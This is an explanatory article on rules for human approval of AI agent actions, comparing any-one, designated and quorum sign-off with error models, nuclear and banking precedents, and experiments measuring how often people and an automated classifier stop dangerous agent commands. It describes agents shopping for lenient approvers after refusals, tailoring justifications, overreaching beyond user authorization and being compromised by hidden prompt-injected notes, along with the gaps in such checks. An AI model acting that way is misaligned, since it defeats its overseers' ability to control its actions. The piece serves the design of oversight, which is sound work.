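# One approver or several: rules for human sign-off on AI actions

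## What an approval rule is and where the main designs come from

An approval rule specifies who must agree before an action can go ahead. Banks use such rules for payments, software teams for code changes, and air forces for nuclear missile launches. Companies that let AI systems act on their computers have adopted the same idea. The system proposes a risky step and waits for a person to approve it.

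Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, is cleaning up a company's servers. It asks to delete a production database, the live data that customers depend on. Five engineers can approve the deletion. The agent is the *requester*, the person or AI system that asks for approval of an action. Each engineer is an *approver*, a person entitled to say yes or no to the request.

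The company could choose among three rules. Under *any-one approval*, the request goes to all five engineers, and a yes from any of them is enough. Under *designated approval*, the company names one engineer, perhaps whoever is on call that day, and only that engineer's yes counts. Under a *quorum*, at least k of n approvers must say yes, in this case two of five.

Now suppose the request is a mistake because the agent has confused the live database with an old test copy. Four of the engineers would notice and refuse, but the fifth is at the end of a long shift and trusts the agent's summary. Any-one approval lets the deletion through once that engineer approves it. Designated approval stops it unless the tired engineer is on call. The quorum stops it because no second engineer approves it.

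The ranking reverses if the company really has retired the database and it should be deleted, but only one engineer knows this and the other four refuse out of caution. Any-one approval then gives the right result, and the quorum gives the wrong one. Both cases have one yes and four noes, so a rule that only counts votes must treat them alike.

| Engineers who would say yes | Any-one approval | Designated approval, engineer picked at random | Two-of-five quorum |
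|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| One | Approved | Approved 1 time in 5 | Refused |
| Two | Approved | Approved 2 times in 5 | Approved |
| Four | Approved | Approved 4 times in 5 | Approved |

The table assumes that the agent asks once and that every engineer who receives the request answers it. Even so, the row for two shows that a two-of-five quorum passes a request that three of the five engineers would turn down, while a single designated engineer would refuse it more often than not. Requiring more signatures does not always make a rule stricter, because strictness also depends on how many people the requester can ask.

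The phrase "single sign-off" is a poor description of a rule because a policy that "one engineer must sign off on deletions" fits both any-one and designated approval. If the list of approvers grows from five names to fifty, any-one approval becomes more permissive with every lenient newcomer, since a request needs only one approver to accept it. Designated approval changes only to the extent that the newcomers are stricter or more lenient than the engineers already on the list. But if the on-call engineer is away and the requester may pick the substitute, designated approval becomes close to any-one approval.

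A rule also has to specify what happens when nobody answers a request. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that access decisions be based on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. They reasoned that people quickly notice a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but may not notice one that wrongly allows it in normal use. Applied to the database, this principle means that an unanswered request is refused.

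### Two errors and three threats

A *false approval* is the approval of an action that should have been refused, and a *false refusal* is the refusal of one that should have been approved. "Should" refers to what the company would want if it knew all the relevant facts, so approving a reckless deletion is still a false approval even if the deletion happens to do no damage.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. If the company has no backup, a false approval destroys the data permanently, whereas after a false refusal the database is still there and the agent can ask again. US government security guidance reflects this difference. *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces a control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that requires two qualified people for the deletion of whatever backup information an organisation specifies.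 Both must have the skill to tell whether the deletion fits the organisation's policies. For commands that don't involve backups, NIST has a general dual authorization control, which lets the organisation specify which actions need two people.

False refusals and delays can also be dangerous when an action is urgent. Under the general control in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, organisations should weigh the risk of dual authorization where they need an immediate response. The U.S. Air Force's nuclear safety instruction (2020) lets crews depart from its two-person requirement when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon's security. Such an exception needs its own safeguard, or a requester can get round the rule by declaring an emergency.

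How well a rule works depends on what goes wrong, and there are three threats to keep apart.

One problem is an honest mistake, such as the agent mixing up two databases or an engineer misreading a name. A second approver helps if that person would catch the error, but helps less when both engineers rely on the same misleading summary from the agent. Such a *shared failure*, in which several approvers err for the same reason, can defeat a quorum of any size.

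Another threat is a dishonest or compromised approver, either an engineer who wants the data gone or an intruder who has taken over an engineer's account. Under any-one approval, the intruder can use whichever of the five accounts is easiest to break into. Designated approval narrows the target to the engineer on duty, though an intruder who knows the rota also knows whom to attack. Under the quorum, the intruder needs two accounts. Bad approvers can also block a legitimate deletion by refusing it. Any-one approval resists this best, because all five engineers would have to refuse. Blocking takes four engineers under the two-of-five quorum and only the one on duty under designated approval.

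The remaining threat comes from the requester. *Approver shopping* means seeking out a lenient approver, or asking again after a refusal, until someone says yes. The rule can fail even if all five engineers are honest and careful, because each new request is another chance of a mistaken yes. Designated approval keeps the agent from asking the other four engineers, but by itself it does not stop the agent from sending the same engineer a second, better-worded request. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task will shop for approvers even if it has no plan to deceive them.

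### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The best-known approval rule, the two-man rule, arose from concern about what one person could do alone with a nuclear weapon. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* quotes a later recollection by Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, that before 1957 a single airman might sometimes have had access to a nuclear weapon. Iklé adds that the RAND study recommended coded locks and two people at all critical controls. His RAND memorandum of October 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, became a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Reiter, in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates the two-man rule to the late 1950s and says it was aimed at "a single deranged officer or unauthorized civilian".

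Minuteman missile crews worked under a strict two-person rule. A coded order reached two officers in an underground control centre. According to the National Park Service, once they agreed that the message was authentic, they unlocked their padlocks on a red metal box that held two launch keys. Each officer took one key to a separate console. The officers had to turn the keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart, so nobody could do it alone, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The launch also needed a further "vote" from another control centre or an airborne command post.

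Locks and distance guaranteed only that two people took part. To ensure that the second person is useful, the U.S. Air Force restricts who can serve on a two-person team. Its instruction requires each member to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized step promptly. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. By that standard, an engineer who cannot tell a production database from a test copy would not count as a second approver.

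Two people can both be competent without being independent. The security researcher Matt Blaze, writing about missile launch crews, suggests that groupthink could leave close co-workers open to the same temptations and irrationalities. He also sees why the Air Force would accept this, because a launch takes fast teamwork and cohesive crews are better at it.

The missile rule only partly transfers to the database, because the officers had a narrower question to answer. They checked whether the order was genuine. The US President decided whether a launch was wise and needed nobody's agreement. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that this is an exception, since a two-person rule is standard everywhere else in the handling of nuclear weapons. The engineers have to judge whether the deletion itself is wise, and honest people disagree about that far more often than about whether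 two codes match.

Other nuclear states divide the top-level decision among several people, at least on paper. Russia is believed to use a two-of-three quorum of the President, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same person headed both when Wellerstein wrote. Wellerstein concludes that a system that divides roles to create a check should never let one person hold them all. A company breaks that principle if one engineer controls two of its five approver accounts.

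### Separation of duties in banks and computers

Banks split a transaction between a maker, who enters it, and a checker, who confirms it. This maker-checker rule is meant to stop a single employee from moving money alone, whether by mistake or through fraud. Bankers also call it the four-eyes principle because it involves two people, but only the checker approves. If the AI agent is the maker and any of the five engineers can be the checker, one engineer's approval would satisfy the rule for the database deletion.

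Maker-checker is one application of *separation of duties*, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both start and complete it. Accountants commonly distinguish four functions that one person should not combine: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, keeping the records, and reconciling the records with the asset. Separation of duties differs from a quorum, which sets how many people must agree to a step, and a company can have either without the other. If an engineer sets the agent its task and then approves the deletion that the agent asks for, the engineer has both started and completed the job, because the agent does not count as a second person.

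Saltzer and Schroeder brought the two-key idea into computer security as "separation of privilege", and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973. If a mechanism needs two keys, they argued, its owner can keep the keys apart and make different people, organisations or programs responsible for each, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The argument covers a single failure, whether an honest mistake or a dishonest keyholder, but two keys offer no protection when one deception fools both keyholders. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings to prompt a closer look at a design, rather than as absolute rules.

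In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care at least as much about correct records as about secrecy, which was the focus of military computer security at the time. They also argued that the people best placed to corrupt those records are employees authorized to use the system. Their model lets users change important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. The model separates duties in two ways. The list must divide the work so that no user can complete a sensitive transaction alone, and whoever certifies a program for the list may not also run it. The second rule protects the first, because an employee who could rewrite the list could assign both halves of a transaction to one person. For the database, this means that neither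 the agent nor the engineers who approve its requests should be able to edit the list of approvers.

All four designs guard against one person acting alone, through error, madness or dishonesty. None was designed for a requester that could make thousands of tailored requests. A launch order had to carry the right codes, and persuasion could not replace them. The maker in a bank is an identifiable employee who could be fired, and who can ask only a few colleagues to approve a bad payment before one of them tells someone else.

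Saltzer and Schroeder do discuss repeated attempts, but as guesses at a password. Their "work factor" compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be adequate against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in less than half a second. The effort of asking has protected human approvers in much the same way, and an AI agent removes most of that effort. After every refusal, the agent can write a new justification tailored to the engineer who will read it.

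## How an approval rule combines the errors of its approvers

Suppose the agent asks only once, and every engineer who receives the request reads it honestly and answers. The engineers will still make mistakes, and the approval rule determines how often those mistakes lead the company to a wrong decision.

In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed the standard model of how approvers' errors combine. They wanted to compare market economies, where an inventor can take a rejected idea to another firm, with bureaucracies, where one refusal can stop it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) starts from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and argues that an organisation's structure affects how these errors add up. It calls the structure a *polyarchy* if any one member can accept a project, and a *hierarchy*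 if every level must approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the *committee*, which accepts a project if at least k of its n members do.

These structures match the approval rules for the database. A polyarchy uses any-one approval, a committee uses a quorum, and a hierarchy uses the strictest quorum, where k equals n. Designated approval matches an organisation with one member.

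### The chance that a request gets through

This model describes an approver by two numbers: the chance of approving a bad request and the chance of approving a good one. An approver with any skill is more likely to approve a good request than a bad one.

Take requests of one kind, say bad ones, and suppose that each of five engineers approves them with probability p. The chance that two particular engineers say yes and the other three say no is p² × (1 − p)³. There are ten ways to pick two engineers out of five, so the chance of exactly two yeses is ten times that. In general, the chance of exactly j yeses from n approvers is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. A request meets the quorum if it gets k yeses or any larger number, so the last step is to add up those cases:

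Chance of approval = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

The formula assumes that approvers err independently: if we already know whether a request is good or bad, learning one engineer's answer must not help us predict another's. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explicitly assumes both independence and equal error rates across members. Shared failures violate independence, so the percentages below make any quorum prone to them look more reliable than it is.

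Suppose each engineer approves 10% of bad requests and 90% of good ones.

| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Good requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One designated engineer | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.999% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 99.95% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

When any one approval is enough, five fairly careful people let through four times as many bad requests as any of them would alone. Compared with a single engineer, the two-of-five quorum approves fewer bad requests and refuses fewer good ones, and three-of-five does much better on both. Requiring all five approvals instead of three removes almost all of the remaining false approvals, but the company then refuses 41% of good requests instead of 0.9%.

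Sah and Stiglitz use the formula to show that raising k by one always lowers the chance of approval, because requests with exactly k yeses no longer pass. In the example, 7.3% of bad requests get exactly two yeses, and a company stops these when it moves from two-of-five to three-of-five.

Adding a member while k stays the same always raises the chance of approval, because the new member may supply the one yes that was missing. With a quorum of two, exactly one of five engineers approves in 33% of bad requests, and a sixth engineer approves a tenth of those. The share of bad requests that pass rises from 8.1% to 11.4%. It reaches 26% with ten engineers, 61% with twenty and 97% with fifty. In an extension of the model to committees of AI systems, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, proved that a committee that keeps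 growing while k stays fixed ends up accepting everything, good or bad.

If the approvers' errors are not independent, the size of both effects may change but their direction does not, provided that changing the rule does not alter how anyone votes. This is because any request with three yeses also has two, and an extra approver can add a yes but cannot remove one.

In practice, fifty people will rarely all read the same request, so the relevant n is the number of approvers the requester can reach.

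### When one approver is more lenient than the rest

Real approvers differ in how many bad requests they approve. Suppose four of the five engineers each pass 1% of bad requests and the fifth passes half. The table shows how many bad requests get through in this case, and how many would get through if one or two of the five approved every request and the others still passed 1%.

| Rule | One passes 50% | One always says yes | Two always say yes |
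|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| One engineer, designated at random | 10.8% | 20.8% | 40.6% |
| Two of five | 2.0% | 3.9% | 100% |
| Three of five | 0.03% | 0.06% | 3.0% |

Under any-one approval, the lenient engineer accounts for almost all of the 52%. If the other four never made a mistake, the figure would still be 50%. The group's false-approval rate can't fall below that of its most lenient member, because that member's approval is enough on its own. This is true even if the engineers' errors are related. Training the strict engineers would therefore barely reduce false approvals, whereas taking the lenient one off the list would cut them from 52% to 3.9%.

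Unanimity has the mirror-image problem. If all five must agree, good requests can't pass more often than the most cautious engineer passes them.

Random designation yields the average of the five error rates, 10.8%, because each engineer decides a fifth of the requests. The spread of leniency among the engineers doesn't affect this figure, but it greatly affects the other rules. If all five engineers passed 10.8% of bad requests, any-one approval would let through 44% and two-of-five approval would let through 9.3%. Concentrating the same average leniency in one engineer makes any-one approval worse. It makes two-of-five approval better, because the lenient engineer can supply only one of the two approvals and the other has to come from someone who errs 1% of the time.

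The quorum can also avoid refusing many good requests. Suppose the strict engineers each pass only 80% of good requests, while the lenient one passes 99%. Two-of-five then passes 99.8% of good requests, compared with 83.8% for random designation.

An approver who always says yes could be an inattentive engineer, a corrupt one, or an intruder with a stolen account. Each such approver supplies one of the required approvals. With one of them, a two-of-five quorum needs only one approval from the other four engineers, and 3.9% of bad requests pass. With two, every request passes. In general, m approvers who always say yes turn a k-of-n rule into a (k − m)-of-(n − m) rule, and once m reaches k, the rule no longer blocks any request.

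*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a secret key into n pieces, any k of which restore it. Its example is a company whose executives sign cheques digitally. Giving every executive the full key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate is safe but inconvenient. If three executives must sign, a dishonest one needs at least two accomplices. The same count applies to approvals, except that honest approvers sometimes approve a bad action by mistake, whereas the example assumes honest executives never sign a bad cheque. Dishonest approvers who are too few to meet the requirement therefore still make a bad approval more likely, because fewer honest approvers have to make a mistake.

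An approver can also block requests by always refusing, or by never answering when silence counts as a no. The k approvals must then come from the other n − 1 people. Shamir recommends setting n to 2k − 1, as in three-of-five, so that an opponent who controls k − 1 pieces of a key can neither use the key nor destroy it. Under a three-of-five rule, two bad engineers could not delete the database by themselves or stop the other three from deleting it. But those three would all have to agree, and if each independently approves 90% of good requests, all three will approve only 73% of them.

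Shamir also describes a scheme that gives an executive one piece of the key, a vice-president two and the president three. Any three pieces are enough to sign, so the president can sign alone. In an approval rule, such weights make sense only if more senior approvers judge the request better. If the president approved whatever the agent proposed, every proposal would pass, just as it would if any one approver's consent were enough.

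### Choosing how many approvals to require

The best k depends on how many requests are bad and how much each error costs. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into one ratio, which they call β:

β = (share of requests that are bad × cost of a false approval) ÷ (share that are good × cost of a false refusal)

A false refusal loses the company whatever it would have gained from the action. If β is 1, the company would break even on average by approving everything unread.

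Sah explains the choice of k as the smallest number of approvals at which a request is worth accepting. For the engineers who pass 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, a yes is nine times as likely for a good request as for a bad one, so each yes multiplies the odds that the request is good by nine, and each no divides them by nine. Three yeses and two noes multiply the odds by nine overall, while two yeses and three noes divide them by nine. The company should accept a request if the votes multiply the odds by more than β. The best rule is therefore two-of-five when β lies between 1/729 and 1/9, three-of-five between 1/9 and 9, four-of-five between 9 and 729, and unanimity above that. Any-one approval is best only when β is below 1/729, and below 1/59,049 the company should accept every request without asking.

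Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are bad, and a false approval does 100 times as much harm as a false refusal. Then β is about 5.3. The totals below count the harm from one false refusal as 1.

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designated engineer | 5 | 95 | 595 |
| Any one of five | 20 | 0.01 | 2,048 |
| Two of five | 4.1 | 0.4 | 408 |
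| Three of five | 0.4 | 8.1 | 51 |
| Four of five | 0.02 | 77 | 80 |
| All five | 0.0005 | 389 | 389 |

Requiring three of five approvals leads to the lowest loss from errors, as expected from the thresholds. Accepting any one approval leads to more than three times the loss of relying on a single engineer. Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all false approvals, but it rejects so much good work that the loss is almost as high as with two of five.

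The company doesn't need to know its costs precisely, because with 5% of requests bad, three-of-five remains the best rule if a false approval costs anywhere from 3 to 170 times as much as a false refusal. Li and Hai recommend the same kind of check. An organisation can estimate the share of bad requests from past cases that someone has since judged, then see whether one k stays best over the plausible range of β.

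A single k for everything an agent does will still be too strict for some actions and too lax for others. If only one request in a thousand is bad and the two errors do equal harm, as might be true of renaming a file, β is about 1/1,000 and any-one approval is best. If 5% of requests are bad and a false approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, β is about 53 and the company should require four of the five approvers to agree.

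The best k also depends on the approvers' skill and habits. Suppose each engineer passes 99% of good requests but also 40% of bad ones, as a busy person who approves almost everything might. A yes from such an engineer multiplies the odds that the request is good by only 2.5, while a no divides them by 60. With β still at 5.3, the best rule is now unanimity, which passes 95% of good requests and 1% of bad ones. Three-of-five would pass 32% of the bad ones. Unanimity works well with lenient approvers because they rarely refuse good requests, so the rule blocks few of them. The calculation depends heavily on the engineers' errors being independent, though, and people who approve almost everything may well do so for the same reason.

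The number of approvals required, k, should increase with the number of approvers, n, but more slowly. When approvers are as likely to pass a bad request as to refuse a good one, Sah and Stiglitz find that k should rise by one for every two approvers added. A company that goes from five such engineers to seven should therefore require four approvals instead of three.

Li and Hai tested whether choosing k according to the harm of each kind of error helps when the approvers are AI systems. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers: checking factual claims, checking solutions to maths problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They measured each model's error rates on half of the items, chose k for each committee as if errors were independent, and scored the committees on the other half. On a scale where refusing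 every item gives a loss of 100, majority voting had a loss of 60.25 and the chosen k had a loss of 52.50. Allowing for shared errors reduced the loss further, to 50.77. The test gave one kind of error at most four times the weight of the other, and a majority is often close to the best choice in that range. The difference in harm is larger for a company that guards against irreversible actions, so it probably has more to gain from choosing k deliberately.

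When approvers are reasonably good, requiring approval from all of them (a pure hierarchy) or from any one of them (a pure polyarchy) suits only extreme cases. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the Sah–Stiglitz model, similarly concludes that organisations using either rule usually have a better one available.

### The cost of asking

Sah and Stiglitz give a central role to the time people spend on reviews. If reviews took no time, a company could get as close to perfect decisions as it liked by adding independent reviewers and adjusting k.

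The number of reviews depends on whether the company asks everyone at once or one at a time. A committee in their model asks all n members about every project, while a hierarchy stops at the first no and a polyarchy stops at the first yes. If the five engineers each approve 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones, and 95% of requests are good, asking them in turn takes an average of 1.3 reviews per request under any-one approval and 3.9 under unanimity. A three-of-five quorum takes 3.3 if the company stops asking once the result is certain, so it uses less of the engineers' time than unanimity and makes fewer errors.

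By the table's figures, a three-of-five quorum reduces losses from errors by 544 units per 1,000 requests compared with one designated engineer, but takes about 2,300 more reviews. The quorum is therefore worthwhile if a review is less than roughly a quarter as burdensome as a false refusal. That is plausible for deleting a production database, where a few minutes of reading are a small burden compared with a blocked migration. For an agent that asks permission to run every command, the reviews could easily be a greater burden than the errors they prevent.

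Sah and Stiglitz find that when reviews become more expensive, an organisation should reduce both the size of the committee and the number of members who must agree, with the larger reduction in committee size. If members are equally prone to both kinds of error, the share who must agree then moves further from a half, rising when β is above 1 and falling when β is below 1.

Asking approvers one at a time requires fewer reviews but takes longer. If each review adds the same delay, a committee that votes all at once is the fastest of the three structures and a hierarchy is the slowest. Urgency is therefore a reason to ask everyone at once, even though some of the reviews will turn out to be unnecessary.

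### When the lenient rule is better

In the first version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) concluded that the conditions that favor polyarchies, where one approval is enough, seemed more plausible than those that favor hierarchies, where every approver must agree.

With two reviewers, a polyarchy and a hierarchy reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree. The polyarchy then accepts the project because it needs only one approval, while the hierarchy rejects it because it needs both. The polyarchy is therefore better whenever projects with mixed reviews are, on balance, worth accepting.

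A reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Two reviewers disagree about a good project with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) and about a bad one with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the polyarchy does better when disagreement is more likely for good projects than for bad ones. This happens exactly when p₁ + p₂ is less than 1, which means that reviewers refuse good projects more often than they approve bad ones.

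Under these conditions, any-one approval and unanimity do equally well when each reviewer passes 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. If reviewers are more cautious, passing 70% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, any-one approval accepts 91% of the good projects and 10% of the bad, while unanimity accepts 49% and 0.25%. Any-one approval is clearly better here because the second reviewer often passes good projects that the first rejects. Unanimity is better when reviewers are lax. If they pass 99% of good projects and 40% of bad ones, any-one approval accepts 64% of the bad projects and unanimity accepts 16%, while both rules accept nearly all the good ones.

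Sah and Stiglitz considered business ideas that are mostly unprofitable and reviewers who reject more than half of what they see. An engineer who instead approves most of an agent's routine requests is more likely to make false approvals, so giving a second engineer the power to refuse helps more than giving a second engineer the power to approve.

The comparison so far holds each reviewer's error rates fixed, but people may adjust to the rule they work under. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in a later draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, let reviewers choose how promising a project must look before they approve it. Reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher bar because they know that nobody will recheck a yes and that other reviewers have already turned down some of the projects they see. Reviewers in a hierarchy can set a lower bar because someone else also checks. In one worked example,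 this adjustment reversed part of the earlier result, so the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the projects were good.

If both approvers relax in response to the rule, requiring a second one adds less protection than the tables suggest. A rule that lets any one engineer approve would be less dangerous if each engineer treated every yes as final. But the model assumes that reviewers know the rule and the number of other reviewers, and respond to both in the best way. An engineer who sees only an "Approve" button may not know whether anyone else will review the action.

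The 1985 draft also covers veto rules. Letting an action proceed unless both reviewers object has the same outcomes as requiring a yes from either one. A company that announces "the agent will proceed unless all of you object" has therefore adopted any-one approval. If someone fails to answer, the veto version is even weaker, because silence then counts as a yes.

Data on mutual funds support the model's premise that structure affects both kinds of error. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational structure as a determinant of performance*, analysed more than 150,000 stock picks by 609 funds. The way a fund's managers shared decisions affected how many investments it made, how many good ones it missed and how many bad ones it bought.

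### The unilateralist's curse

Any-one approval can fail even when every approver is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same problem among people who all want to do good. Each member of a group can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific result, and will do so only if it seems beneficial overall. If the action is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

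In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. Let p be the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the Sah–Stiglitz formula with k set to 1. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is 16%, and the chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. The rule biases the group toward acting because only the highest estimate counts, even though each person's errors are as likely to be too low as too high.

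A person who knows about the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence, as the reviewers in a polyarchy do. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common and the true values vary as much as the errors. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four, the threshold is one standard deviation. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this adjustment, because their powers of calculation are limited and the value of a real action is seldom a single number that is easy to compare.

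They also consider rules that take the decision away from the most optimistic person. The group could let one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, which amounts to designated approval. This removes the group's bias towards acting, but the group then depends on that member's judgment. A majority vote, which is a quorum rule, also cancels out individual errors. In their five-person calculations, it did almost as well as all-knowing decision-makers would.

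The curse also works in reverse. When any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group refuses too often. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interest rather than a different view of the common good. A company that requires unanimous approval likewise gives each engineer a veto over actions on the database.

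Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour restraint. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, though most people with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. A forum critic cites this admission in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting strong pressure to conform, and that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

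In terms of the Sah–Stiglitz model, this is partly a disagreement about β. If most of the actions that people hold back from are good and the bad ones do limited damage, a rule that lets one optimist proceed will work well. The rule is poorly suited to deleting the only copy of a database, since one mistaken approval can do more harm than many needless refusals.

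## How often people stop a harmful AI action when asked to approve it

When the AI company Anthropic showed 1,053 people a clearly dangerous command, 86% approved it. Most of the calculations so far assumed that engineers approve only 10% of bad requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before a risky step, and the developer approves or refuses. Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

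Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow each action. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate stayed flat in long sessions. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode had allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped the other 110.

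Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read and dispute some of what it proposes. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because it is dangerous, so the two rates measure different things.

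### How far the 13.6% carries over

The testers had nothing at stake. A developer whose own database is in danger might read more carefully, but the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also used only one kind of prompt, a clearly dangerous command, so it doesn't show how people handle requests that are harmful only in context.

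Anthropic published the result to defend making auto mode the default for many customers, which it was about to do. Its article gives no rate of wrongly refused commands for the experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly fills this gap by reporting that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff.

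Anthropic examined sessions on real projects from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could account for part of the gap.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

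### Other experiments with human approvers

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which were malicious. With an ordinary prompt, they refused 45% of the malicious requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. This is probably partly because the volunteers met malicious requests often enough to have reason to keep looking for them, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one in a whole session.

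Many of the malicious requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approver can spot the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues therefore varied what the approver saw and showed each version to 20 people.

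| What the approver saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

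Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary improved on the log by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but this further gain could be due to chance, since the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. Among these overreaching actions, 30 of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Several were mild enough that a reasonable person might welcome them, so 59.6% is not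 a detection rate for dangerous actions.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They set 81% of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked about.

The lowest detection rate comes from an experiment in which the agent misled the user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. For example, a hidden note in a CV could bias the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Technical experts were often more susceptible, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. The result matters for any approver who relies on the agent's account of what it is about to do, although the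 participants were completing tasks rather than answering permission prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning works best if it interrupts the user and is easy to check.

### Where the automated check fails

Auto mode did far worse in an independent stress test than in Anthropic's comparison with people. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine work on software infrastructure. The user's goal was always clear, but the request left open which items the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

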